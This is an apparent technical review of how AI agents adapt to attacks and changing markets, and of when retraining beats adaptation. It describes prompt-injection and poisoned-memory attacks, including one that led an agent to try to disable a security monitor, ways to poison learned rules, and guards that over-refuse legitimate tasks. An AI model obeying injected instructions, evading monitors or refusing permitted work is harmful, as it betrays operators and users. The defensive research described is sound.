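HARD helped much less when attackers rewrote their requests, lowering the attackers' success rate by about 10 percentage points. The policy did better alone than with the gate against attacks spread over several requests. Ruan and colleagues suggest the gate may have stopped the obvious attacks during learning, leaving the policy with fewer failures to learn general principles from. The gap could also be partly luck in a test of this size.

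### Someone has to notice the attack

These systems learn mainly from attacks that have already succeeded, and the operator bears the loss until someone or something detects the attack. Prompt injection often leaves evidence in the agent's records. In the courier's report example, a judge could see that the agent sent money to an account that appeared only in an uploaded document.

A convincing generated photograph leaves no such evidence. The record contains a buyer, a picture of torn sheets and a refund, just as it would for an honest claim. The shop needs information from elsewhere, such as a returned parcel or a link to other false claims. A gang that files 20 false £50 claims a day takes £2,000 if the shop notices after two days and £60,000 if it notices after 60, and a better rule would not recover the money already lost.

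The judge can also label honest cases as attacks. When successful attacks are rare, these mistakes could make up most of the cases it stores, just as most alarms about unfamiliar cases are false. Most new rules would then describe honest customers. Staff could reduce this problem by reviewing the stored cases before SED writes rules from them.

SED made errors of this kind on AgentHarm. Some legitimate tasks involved steps that looked suspicious on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled these episodes harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks. The judge and the agent also used the same language model, so they may make the same mistakes. Le and colleagues did not test whether a better judge would help.

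### When learned rules block honest work

Le and colleagues measured how much rules learned from attacks interfere with legitimate tasks. With 14 rules learned from 11 harmful AgentHarm episodes, the agent's average score on legitimate tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusal rate on them rose from zero to 5.1%. When SED continued to learn during those tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. An operator may therefore want to pause learning when there is no sign of an attack.

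The wording of the rules can limit the damage. Under SED's rules, the agent should not refuse solely because of role-play, urgency or coded language, and should still complete a legitimate task when the surrounding text is suspicious.

Updates that block attacks can also stop an agent from completing the user's task during an attack, and testing only on ordinary tasks can miss this. In one experiment, when Ruan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write HARD's updates, the success rate of poisoned-memory attacks fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and the agent still completed 94.9% of ordinary tasks. But its average score for completing the user's task during an attack fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. When GLM-5.2 wrote the updates, that score rose to 85.9%, so the choice of model that writes the rules can matter a great deal even if the agent that follows them stays the same.

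Testing rules on only a few harmless texts offers little protection against rules that are too broad. CAITLYN's automatic test uses five harmless texts and allows one false alarm, so a rule that wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts would pass about 74% of the time. This may help explain why the final filter removed 20 of the 24 rules that passed the test in the main experiment.

When CAITLYN has no sample of the suspected attack, it first runs a new rule in a trial mode that blocks nothing. Under Liang and colleagues' settings, the rule leaves trial mode after 50 scans without a false alarm and at least one confirmed attack. However, by the same calculation used for rare failures, 50 clean scans rule out only false-alarm rates above about 6%. The marketplace could instead test the rule on a full day's 10,000 cases, but the attack could continue meanwhile.

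### Poisoned memory

A memory that lets an agent learn can also preserve an attacker's instructions for later tasks. In Ruan and colleagues' poisoned-memory test, the agent's memory already contained a false fact, a forged authorisation or a malicious rule when the user made an ordinary request. The undefended agent carried out the attack 63.9% of the time, compared with 20.5% when the instructions were hidden in material it read during the task. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but an agent may well rely on its own notes more than on a web page. In one case, a false procedure in memory led the agent to try to switch off a security monitor.

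HARD lowered the success rate of these attacks to 13.9%, though the paper's text gives 6.7%. It did this by changing the policy and the gate. The false entries stayed in memory, so another agent using the same memory would still be exposed.

Attackers could also exploit the way the system learns. A dishonest seller could stage attacks that resemble a rival's product descriptions, so that the system learns to block the rival. An attacker could also trigger constant updates to run up the operator's costs. By default, CAITLYN waits an hour between updates and makes no more than ten a day. Rule sharing between installations is also off by default. If an operator turns it on, a shared rule must pass automatic tests, a separate review and an inspection by a human expert before other installations can use it.

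Liang and colleagues describe these protections against poisoned rules but do not measure how well they work. SED stores only episodes that its judge labels harmful. This keeps most ordinary text out of its memory, but an attacker would design a staged attack to receive that label.

An operator can limit the damage by letting learned rules add restrictions but never remove them. A poisoned rule could then block legitimate refunds, but it could not approve a payment that the harness would otherwise stop. It also helps to record which incident each rule came from. If staff later discover that someone staged an incident, they can delete only the rules that came from it.

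## How can an agent learn from market results while its weights stay fixed?

A trading agent can write down lessons from past trades, revise its own instructions or move money between several fixed strategies without changing the model's weights. It gets new results every day, but it can take years of results to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. In recent tests, agents that kept lessons did better than matching agents that didn't in some markets and months, and worse in others.

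### How long a record must be to show skill

A judge can often recognise a successful prompt injection from a single case, but it is much harder to tell from a single profitable trade whether the agent's reasoning was right. Suppose an agent buys an airline's shares because of a merger rumour, and the price rises because oil got cheaper. If the agent stores "buy on merger rumours" as a lesson, it is treating a lucky result as evidence for the rule.

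Luck tends to cancel out over a long record. The t-statistic, which is the average return divided by its standard error, measures how clearly the average stands out from luck. With an annual Sharpe ratio of S and a record of Y years,

t ≈ S × √Y

An agent without skill has only about a 2% chance of reaching t = 2, so researchers often use 2 as the threshold. The time needed is (2/S)² years:

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Record needed to reach t = 2 |
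|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 7 | 30 days |

The formula assumes that returns are independent of each other, that the strategy's average return and variability never change, and that nobody picked the agent because of its record. Real markets rarely stay the same for 16 years. Half of the agents with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would also still be below the threshold after 16 years because of bad luck. Such an agent would need about 32 years to have an 80% chance of passing it.

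Luck is even easier to mistake for skill when an agent is picked because it won a contest. If 20 agents without skill traded independently for 30 days, the best would have an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 6.5 on average. Recording returns hourly instead of daily does not help distinguish skill from luck, because the t-statistic depends on the length of the record, not the number of measurements.

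### A month of trading with and without lessons

A 30-day test can show how agents use lessons, but it is too short to show that lessons make them more profitable. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated money to trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares at live prices, from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Each model made decisions every four hours in two separate accounts. It could look up its recent decisions and profits in both, but could store and search for lessons in only one.

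Each lesson recorded a market condition, what happened next and a rule to follow. When the agent searched, the harness ranked lessons by

score = 0.8 × similarity to the current situation + 0.2 × 0.5^(d/7)

where d is the lesson's age in days. The second term halves every week, but it can never add more than 0.2, so an old lesson still ranks first if it is a much closer match.

| Model | Searches | Lessons stored | Quality of use (0 to 1) | Return without lessons | Return with lessons | Change (points) |
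|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 332 | 1 | 0.76 | 3.5% | 2.0% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 712 | 41 | 0.68 | −0.1% | 1.8% | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 319 | 93 | 0.50 | 3.5% | 2.1% | −1.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 291 | 12 | 0.86 | −2.1% | 0.8% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 415 | 11 | 0.74 | 6.8% | 0.3% | −6.5 |

GPT-5.4's single stored lesson warned against buying bitcoin or ether near recent highs. As prices rose, so did the recent highs, so the rule kept seeming to apply. In 88% of the decisions that Zhao and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had nothing new to store. (They also describe a rule for US shares, which their count of one leaves out.)

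Gemini stored the most lessons but scored lowest for using them. Three language models gave these scores, based on whether the agent searched at sensible times and acted on what it found. The judges were versions of three of the models being tested, which is a reason for caution, but all three ranked Grok first and Gemini last.

The returns do not show whether lessons helped. Returns averaged 0.9 percentage points lower with lessons than without them, with a standard error of about 1.7. With this much variation, it would take about 55 pairs of accounts to detect an average change of one point, and the result would still cover only one month of prices. Each pair ran once, so some of the differences may be no larger than those between two identical accounts.

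The evidence that lessons reduced risk is somewhat better. All five accounts with lessons lost less in their worst 5% of periods, and four had a smaller maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from a previous high. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose maximum drawdown was 1.5% with lessons and 1.4% without.

However, the agents with lessons may simply have held more cash. DeepSeek's account with lessons never fell more than 0.13% below its high, which would be surprising if it held a lot of cryptocurrency all month. Returns also varied much less with lessons (0.3% to 2.1%) than without them (−2.1% to 6.8%), as one would expect from smaller bets. If so, an operator could get much of the benefit by capping trade sizes.

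### Moving money between fixed strategies

An agent can also adapt without writing any lessons, by running several fixed strategies and giving more money to those that have recently done well. The strategies could use the same model, instructed to be cautious in one and aggressive in another. Market prices are public, so the agent can calculate what every strategy would have earned, including those it did not use. By contrast, a shop that refuses a refund claim may never learn whether the claim was honest.

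Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published a method for this in 1997, called Hedge:

1. Divide the money equally between N strategies.
2. After each round, give strategy i a loss ℓᵢ between 0, for the best possible result, and 1, for the worst.
3. Multiply its portion of the money, pᵢ, by e^(−ηℓᵢ), then rescale all the portions so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ × e^(−ηℓᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ × e^(−ηℓⱼ)

A larger η makes the method react more strongly to each result. After T rounds,

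agent's total loss − best strategy's total loss ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The left-hand side is the agent's regret, which is how much worse it did than the best single strategy would have done from the start. With the best choice of η, the limit is √(T ln N / 2), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. This holds for any sequence of prices, even if returns are not independent or the market changes.

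The best strategy may change, though. In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published fixed-share, which adds a step to Hedge. In a common version, after each update every strategy gives up a fraction α of its portion, and the method divides this money equally among all the strategies:

new pᵢ = (1 − α) × (pᵢ after the Hedge update) + α/N

Suppose one strategy buys shares that have been rising and another buys shares that have been falling. Let η be 0.693, so that a loss of 1 halves a strategy's portion before rescaling, and let α be 0.1:

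| Round | Loss of "rising" | Loss of "falling" | "Rising" portion afterwards, Hedge | "Rising" portion afterwards, fixed-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 65% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 60% |

With Hedge, the agent loses 0.5, 0.33 and 0.8 in the three rounds, or 1.63 in total. The best single strategy loses 1, so the regret is 0.63, within the limit of 1.26.

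The difference between the methods grows if one strategy wins for a long time. After 20 wins in a row for "rising", Hedge leaves "falling" with only about a millionth of the money, and "falling" then needs 20 wins to hold as much as "rising". Fixed-share leaves "falling" with about 9%, so three wins give it more than half.

Neither method guarantees a profit. If every strategy loses money, so will the agent, and the limits don't include the cost of moving money between strategies. The limits are also very loose over realistic periods. Suppose a loss of 0 means a 2% gain in a day and a loss of 1 means a 2% fall. Over 250 trading days with two strategies, Hedge's limit is about 9.3, which means trailing the better strategy by 37 percentage points in a year.

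Including cash as one of the strategies guarantees that the best strategy never loses money, but the agent could still lose 37 points. For fixed-share, the comparison is with a sequence of strategies that changes m times, and the limit is about

√((T/2) × [(m + 1) ln N + m ln(2.718 T/m)])

With three changes in the year, this comes to about 49, or 195 percentage points, which is more than the whole account. Both methods usually do much better than their worst case, but that depends on the market and is not guaranteed.

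### How much of the past to use

An agent that judges a strategy by its average return has to choose how many months to average. Suppose a strategy earns 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the agent drops it when its recent average turns negative. Then the market changes, and the strategy starts to lose 1% a month.

| Months in the average | Standard error | Chance of dropping the strategy while it is still good | Typical delay in dropping it after the change |
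|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 points | 28% | 1.5 months |
| 12 | 0.9 points | 12% | 6 months |
| 36 | 0.5 points | 2% | 18 months |

The chance of a false alarm applies to each check, so an agent that checks every month will eventually drop a good strategy. A three-month average reacts quickly but is often wrong. With a 36-month average, the agent rarely drops a good strategy before the market changes, but it then keeps the losing strategy long enough to lose about 17% of the money. The best length depends on how often the market changes, which the agent has to learn from the same noisy record.

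An agent can gradually reduce the influence of older results instead of choosing a cut-off. *ACE-Trader* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried this in a system that uses small networks to choose which stored lessons to show a trading model. A result from d trading days ago had a weight of γᵈ. The small networks kept training during the test, so this is another borderline case of adaptation without retraining.

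Returns were highest with γ at 0.8, which halves a result's influence in about three days. At that setting, the networks learn from about as much evidence as nine equally weighted days would provide. Returns were lower with smaller values and with γ at 1, which weights every day in the window equally. The main experiment also used 0.8. According to the paper, this value was chosen without searching on the test period, but half a year of trading is still very little evidence for any particular value.

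### Do written lessons help?

ACE-Trader tries to separate good decisions from lucky ones by comparing two plans under the same prices. One model proposes trades, another model, the critic, looks for evidence against them, and the first model can then revise its plan. Once the new prices are known, the system calculates what the original and revised plans would each have earned from the same starting account, and stores a lesson about whether the revision helped. It separately records whether the critic's warning came true.

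On 17 June 2026, for example, the trader proposed spending 2% of the account on more Amazon shares because a technical indicator suggested they had fallen too far. The critic pointed out that they were still falling and warned of a further drop of more than 3% in five trading days. The trader cancelled the purchase, and Amazon fell 4.4%, so cancelling improved the account's return by 0.09 percentage points. Comparing the two plans removes market movements that affect both equally, so the agent can learn more from the comparison than from the day's profit. But one correct warning about a share that is already falling could easily be luck.

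Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 33 US shares from January to June 2026, after the stated end of the models' training data:

| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trading model alone, asked directly | −19.7% | −1.39 |
| Trader and critic, without learned selection or linked lessons | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| With learned selection of lessons | 10.1% | 1.53 |
| With learned selection and linked lessons | 12.4% | 2.02 |
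| Buying and holding equal amounts of the 33 shares | 8.7% | 1.38 |
| Buying and holding the Nasdaq index | 12.8% | 1.34 |

Each addition improved the result, but an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. Because the versions traded at the same prices, luck may affect the differences between them less than it affects each version's ratio. It is hard to know how much less without repeated runs or tests over other periods.

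Adding the trader-and-critic process produced the largest improvement, before any learned selection of lessons was added. Part of the full system's advantage over the model alone came from trading less. The model alone traded about 129% of the account's value each day, which at the test's fee of 0.05% per trade would cost roughly 8% of the account over six months. The full system traded about 15% a day, which would cost roughly 1%.

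Lessons can also change an agent's instructions directly. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveTrade*, had a language model read the agent's recent decisions and results at regular intervals and rewrite its instructions. The trading model, GPT-5-mini, stayed fixed and could buy 15 large US companies or hold cash. A matching agent had the same tools but kept its original instructions. All three months came after the model's training data:

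| | January 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 3.3% | −4.7% | 4.9% |
| Rewritten instructions | 5.1% | −6.6% | 6.8% |
| Buy-and-hold | 4.1% | −2.5% | 5.8% |

Rewriting the instructions helped when prices were flat or rising but did harm in April, when prices fell sharply and then recovered. Two other versions that rewrote their instructions also lost more in April than either agent with fixed instructions. The returns of all three varied less from day to day, so the agents may have learned a sensible caution too late to avoid the fall and then missed part of the recovery.

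Rewriting the instructions changed which measures the agent calculated. With the original instructions, it calculated the same five on at least 90% of days in all three months. After the rewrite, it added an estimate of extreme losses in April and measures of price trends in September. The added risk estimate did not prevent a larger loss in April.

*FinEvolveBench* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of storing experience over a longer period. Two models with fixed weights read Chinese financial news on 300 trading days, from January 2025 to March 2026. They predicted how 31 industries would perform relative to the market over the next 10, 20 and 40 trading days, and could learn from each prediction only after the period it covered had ended. Without stored experience, the correlation between predictions and results was about 0.02 to 0.07.

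The test measured two kinds of correlation for each method, model and period, which gives 60 comparisons. Stored experience improved the correlation in only 14. Four of those gains came from a method called ReasoningBank at 40 days. These four are uncertain because 300 days contain only seven complete 40-day periods that do not overlap. The models' training data may also cover part of the test, although this would affect the versions both with and without experience.

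A lesson from past results can mislead an agent. Some of the agents had learned from earlier experience that shipping companies recover when tariffs fall. On 30 May 2025, the news included a 19.8% drop in US goods imports and weaker activity at ports. The model without stored experience correctly predicted that transport shares would trail the market, which they did by 10.8 percentage points over 40 days. Four of the five methods predicted the opposite. Two of them noted the bad news but still followed the old lesson.

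Whether stored experience helps can depend on the market. *AlphaMemo* (2026) uses it to search for formulas that predict share returns. Compared with a matching search without memory, this improved predictions for the CSI 500, an index of Chinese companies, but not for the S&P 500.

### Matching lessons to the market regime

An agent that keeps every rule it learns will follow some that no longer hold, but if it deletes those that fail, it may have to learn them again when earlier market conditions return. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid both problems by keeping a log of when each rule helped or hurt and what the market was like at the time. The system can switch off a rule that keeps failing but saves its log, so it can recognise when the rule might be useful again.

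In one reported test, the same lessons made an agent's forecasts worse than having no lessons when it lacked this kind of management, and much better when the management was in place. But the test used 2017 prices for five famous companies, including Apple and Amazon, and the models may have learned from their training data how those shares performed.

A log also needs many entries before it can show whether a rule works. A rule no better than a coin toss has a 36% chance of being right at least five times out of eight. Some systems store a lesson after a single result. One such lesson in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) is to sell a small part of a holding when its price is above two estimates of its value. The lesson applies only when the market is easy to trade in and prices have a clear direction, and its only recorded support is one episode with a small profit.

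Labelling a lesson with a market regime can keep the agent from using it at the wrong time, but it leaves less evidence for each lesson. If a regime occurs a quarter of the time, collecting 16 years of results from it takes 64 years.

Agents can learn about risk much faster than about profit. Suppose daily returns are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1% in a calm market and 3% in a turbulent one. A 3% fall is then about 18 times as likely on a turbulent day as on a calm one. An agent that gave turbulence a 5% probability would raise it to about 49% after one such fall and 95% after two in a row, ignoring the small chance that the market changed state between the two days. It could then make smaller trades, although it would still not know whether prices were about to recover.

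Nguyen and Pham suggest that agents need to detect regime changes explicitly. Without such detection, the harness should stop retrieving old lessons when volatility or losses are unusually high. Among the systems in their survey, only HedgeAgents explicitly addresses regime changes. It reported a 405% return from 2021 to 2023, before trading costs, but a total return does not show how much the adaptation contributed. An operator could measure that by running two copies of an agent, only one with regime detection, through several crashes and recoveries.

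## When is retraining better than adaptation?

Retraining is usually better when an agent lacks a skill that instructions can't supply, or when a change lasts long enough to justify training and testing a new model. Adaptation is better in the first hours of an attack, because an operator can add a rule long before a retrained model is ready.

| | Adaptation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours for a rule or limit | Usually days to weeks, including data collection and tests |
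| Cost | Small for each change, but the agent may process extra text on every case | Large each time, with little extra cost per case afterwards |
| Data needed | One confirmed incident can be enough | Often hundreds or thousands of reviewed cases |
| Reach | Cases where the harness retrieves the rule or runs the check | Potentially every case, including ones nobody meant to change |
| Forgetting | Old skills stay in the weights, though a rule can suppress them | Training can damage old skills |
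| Reversibility | Operators can delete a single rule | Operators can restore the old version, but can't easily remove a single lesson |
| Ease of audit | People can read a rule, but the memory may change every day | People can't read a change in the weights, but the new version stays the same while they test it |

A small image classifier may take only minutes to retrain, while a badly written rule can block thousands of honest customers in a day. However, an operator who rents a model may have few ways to retrain it. If the provider replaces that model, the operator can probably reuse its rules after retesting them, but would have to repeat any fine-tuning.

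### Missing skills and missing information

A rule can only direct abilities the model already has. If the marketplace's agent can't tell a real photo of torn cotton from a generated one, an instruction to check the fibres won't help much. Training on several thousand real and generated pictures might teach it the difference. Until then, the operator has to work around the problem, for instance by asking for the item back.

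*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill that instructions alone did not produce. Its guard, ShadowMem, looks for attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a confidential document, look up an outside contact and then email the document to that person.

The guard is a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Before each action, it updates its notes on anything relevant to security and uses them to approve or reject the action. During training, the guard earns a reward for each correct decision. Its notes at step t also earn credit for later decisions:

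credit for notes = Σ γ^(k−t) × cₖ, for every step k from t onwards

Here cₖ is 1 if decision k is correct and 0 if not. With γ at 0.25, the notes get full credit for the current decision, a quarter for the next and a sixteenth for the one after that. This trains the guard to keep details that become important later.

| Version of the guard | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
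| No guard | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, without notes | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Trained, without notes | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Untrained, with notes | 0% | 0% |
| With notes, trained only to make decisions | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| With notes, trained to write them and make decisions | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained guard with notes stopped every attack by rejecting everything. GPT-5-mini, a larger model, also rejected everything when it followed the same instructions without training. Training therefore taught the guard to tell dangerous actions from ordinary ones, although better instructions or worked examples might have achieved some of this.

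The fully trained guard's results are consistent with a test of 24 attacks and 18 harmless tasks, in which two attacks succeeded and the guard wrongly stopped one harmless task. The difference between 8.3% and 12.5% would then be a single attack. The rise in harmless tasks allowed, from 0% to 94.4%, is much too large to be luck.

ShadowMem is another borderline case, because the agent it protects, built on GPT-5.1, keeps its original weights.

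Attacks succeeded 25% of the time when the attacker could read the guard's notes and reasons and used a much stronger model to rewrite its requests. In one case, the attacker justified deleting a file by claiming that an approved copy existed elsewhere, which the guard had no way to check. More training would not supply this information, but a tool that looked for the copy could.

### Training an agent to resist prompt injection

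Developers often train a model on attacks that another model has found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that finding more attacks does not necessarily produce a more robust agent. In its tests on the small model Qwen3-4B, the automated attacker PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 training tasks, and another, RL-Hammer, succeeded on 33%.

He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to train one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks. The strongest of three unseen attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% of the time against the other copy. PISmith's collection was larger but gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons.

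A likely reason is that both attackers found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. PIPETTE therefore gives its attacker an extra reward for variety:

extra reward = success × (1 − share explained)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't. The share explained ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the strategies found so far account for the new attack. A successful attack scores close to 0 if it only rewords an old one and close to 1 if it uses a new strategy. A language model estimates the share explained, and He and colleagues did not check its estimates against human judgements.

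The agent then trains on the collected attacks. It learns to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. One score for the whole task would be poor feedback, because an agent that stopped too early would score zero, just like one that obeyed the attacker. PIPETTE also scores each small piece of the agent's output, roughly a word:

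word score = log [P(word | told to ignore the attack) / P(word | told to obey it)]

Training favours words with high scores. The agent can then learn to ignore the attack without abandoning the user's task.

In the hardest test, an attacker could make up to 248 attempts on each of 40 tasks and learn from the results. These are its success rates:

| Model | Before this training | Earlier training method | PIPETTE |
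|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

A rate of 2.5% is one success in 40, so small differences mean little. The attacker was also a small model, and a stronger one would probably succeed more often. He and colleagues ran the cycle of attack and training only once, so the test may have missed weaknesses that training created.

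They also compared PIPETTE with defences that leave the agent's weights fixed. These results are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five kinds of fixed attack on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
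| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The trained agent was slightly more secure than CaMeL and completed many more tasks under attack. When a detector discards a suspicious document, it also discards information the user needs. The trained agent can ignore the attacker's instruction and use the rest of the document.

This is good evidence for retraining over fixed safeguards, but it doesn't show whether retraining beats adaptation. None of the other defences learned from attacks during the test the way Self-Evolving Defense does, and none was tested against the adaptive attacker. The training tasks also shared some tools with the test tasks, including email and banking, so the test was easier than an entirely new setting would be.

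### Why training can damage old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a model trains on something new. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks.

Suppose one weight, w, affects two tasks. The error on the old task is w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the error on the new task is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Training only on the new task moves w from 0 to 1 and raises the old error from 0 to 1. Training on an equal mix of both moves w to 0.5, where each error is 0.25.

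A large model has billions of weights, so it can often learn a new task through weights that matter little to the old ones. A method called elastic weight consolidation encourages this by adding a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ × Σ Fⱼ × (wⱼ − wⱼ*)²

Here wⱼ* is the old value of a weight, Fⱼ estimates how much earlier performance depended on it, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the one-weight example, if λ × F is 9, w settles at 0.1. The old error rises only to 0.01, but the new error is still 0.81. The penalty can therefore protect old skills but limit new learning.

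OpenEvoShield, the continually trained detector from Zhang and colleagues, uses this penalty. Removing it made almost no difference in the first 30 rounds. In the last 30, removing it raised the attack success rate from 15.8% to 27.8% and the share of harmless agents wrongly flagged from 4.8% to 11.8%. Making the penalty ten times as strong as the default weakened the defence when new variants were arriving, probably because the detector could not change enough.

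Training can also make an agent too cautious to use skills it still has. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks before it was trained on attacks. After it was trained to copy recorded actions, it completed as few as 15. When it was instead rewarded for its own successful attempts, it completed 25 to 34. With PIPETTE's full method it completed 40, so training on attacks doesn't have to reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

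Retraining on harmless material can also weaken safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary data made models somewhat more likely to help with harmful requests. A marketplace that retrains its agent on refund claims should therefore repeat its tests for prompt injection, even if none of the new data involves it.

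### Does an agent learn more from examples in context or in training?

A fair comparison of retraining and adaptation would give two copies of an agent the same new cases, then let one keep them in memory and train the other on them. Several studies come close to this, but each leaves out something important.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways to block new jailbreaks after seeing one example of each strategy. A language model writes many variants of each example for the methods to use. The best method used them to fine-tune a classifier that checks inputs before they reach the main model. It cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on attacks similar to the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 on a less familiar set.

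Training did better on this test than one of the other methods, which put similar examples in a guard model's context. But the test covered only guards for models available in 2024, and the main model's weights stayed fixed.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using models of the same size and the same number of examples. Both handled unfamiliar test sets about equally well. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better at some kinds of reasoning, such as reversing a stated relation, when they could read the information in context than when they had learned it through fine-tuning. Neither study tested agents against attackers or in changing markets.

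*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of agent on a simulated company network. Most trained on versions of the network that differed only in the machines' addresses, and all then faced a version with new addresses. Some stayed fixed. Two others could practise on the new network for 150 episodes and update their weights before the test. Another relied on a large language model with fixed weights and written instructions.

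Agents that had learned to rely on particular addresses failed when the addresses changed. Updating their weights recovered part of the lost performance. One agent with fixed weights, which identified machines by role instead of address, also coped much better with the change. Agents based on a language model succeeded most often, but they cost more to run and sometimes repeated invalid actions.

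This does not show that instructions generally work better than weight updates, because the language model had around 120 billion parameters, while the agents that updated their weights used tiny networks with 64 units in each hidden layer. The success of the agent that used roles is more informative, because it suggests that a better description of the situation can sometimes remove the need to retrain.

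### How often should an operator retrain?

Suppose that retraining costs C, including data collection and testing, and brings the extra loss from outdated training down to zero. The daily loss then grows by k each day. If the operator retrains every T days, the extra loss averages kT/2 a day, so

average daily cost = C/T + kT/2

Retraining more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

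T = √(2C/k), with an average daily cost of √(2Ck)

Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

If retraining costs $50,000 and k is $100, the best retraining interval is about 32 days and the average cost is about $3,160 a day. If adaptation costs $500 a day and reduces k to $25, the best interval rises to about 63 days and the total cost falls to about $2,080 a day, including the $500. Adaptation would save money at any price up to about $1,580 a day. If it reduced k by only 10%, it would save money only at prices up to about $160 a day.

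The interval doesn't have to be exact. Retraining twice as often as the formula suggests, or half as often, raises the average cost by only 25%. An estimate of k that is four times too high or too low has the same effect.

Slow confirmation of fraud can be much more expensive. If the newest reliable data are D days old when the retrained model goes into use, the average daily cost rises by k × D. A 30-day delay adds $3,000 a day without adaptation and $750 with it. Confirming cases faster reduces this added cost, but retraining more often doesn't.

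Small models are worth retraining much more often. At the same k of $100, an operator who could refit a volatility model for $5 should do so at least once a day.

The formula assumes that change is steady and that retraining fully repairs the agent. But a new model can change how customers and fraudsters behave, as work on performative prediction showed, so the loss may never return to zero.

An operator can also decide whether to retrain as new data arrive, instead of following a schedule. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents a method that weighs the estimated cost of keeping an old model against the cost of retraining it. On real data, it cost less overall than methods that retrained whenever they detected a change. Such a method would be harder to use for fraud-detection agents, because their operators may not know what recent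 mistakes cost until months later.

### Responding to a sudden attack

The cost model fails when losses jump instead of growing steadily. Suppose a gang finds a new fraud method that costs a company $20,000 a day from the start. Nobody notices for ten days, and retraining takes another 14. Staff can write a rule in six hours that stops 80% of the remaining loss. A permanent refund limit would halve the loss from the first day.

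| Response | Loss before detection | Loss from detection until the retrained model is ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | $200,000 | $280,000 | $480,000 |
| Rule, then retraining | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
| Permanent limit, rule, then retraining | $100,000 | $30,000 | $130,000 |

These totals leave out the cost of training and the inconvenience of the rule and limit to honest customers. Finishing the training a week earlier would save $140,000 if the company had no other response, but only $14,000 with the rule and limit in place.

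With both in place, the fraud still costs $2,000 a day. A $50,000 retraining that stopped it completely would pay for itself in 25 days. If the gang is likely to change methods sooner, it may be better to wait and train on several new methods together.

Continual training can help with repeated attacks, but it may not keep up with new variants. In the middle rounds of OpenEvoShield's test, a new attack variant arrived every five rounds, and the detector took five to eight rounds to recover from each.

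Detectors that kept learning did much better than one that stopped. On one set of prompt injections, the attack success rate against a fixed detector, INFA-GUARD, rose from 23.3% in the first 30 rounds to 62.5% in the last 30. Continued training limited INFA-GUARD's rate to 40.5%, and OpenEvoShield limited it to 28.5%. However, the detectors that kept learning received the right answers in every round, and a business that handles refunds rarely gets them that reliably.

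### Who tests the changed agent?

Companies normally test a retrained model before they use it. An agent's memory can change between tests, so the agent that handles customers may differ from the one that passed. If an agent added ten rules a day and each needed 300 tests, the company would have to run 3,000 tests a day.

A more practical approach is to run a short test on each rule, then group the rules into a numbered version and test that version fully every week. Urgent rules could take effect sooner if they only add restrictions and expire unless someone approves them. The company should also record which version the agent used for each decision, since a complaint may arrive after the agent's memory has changed.

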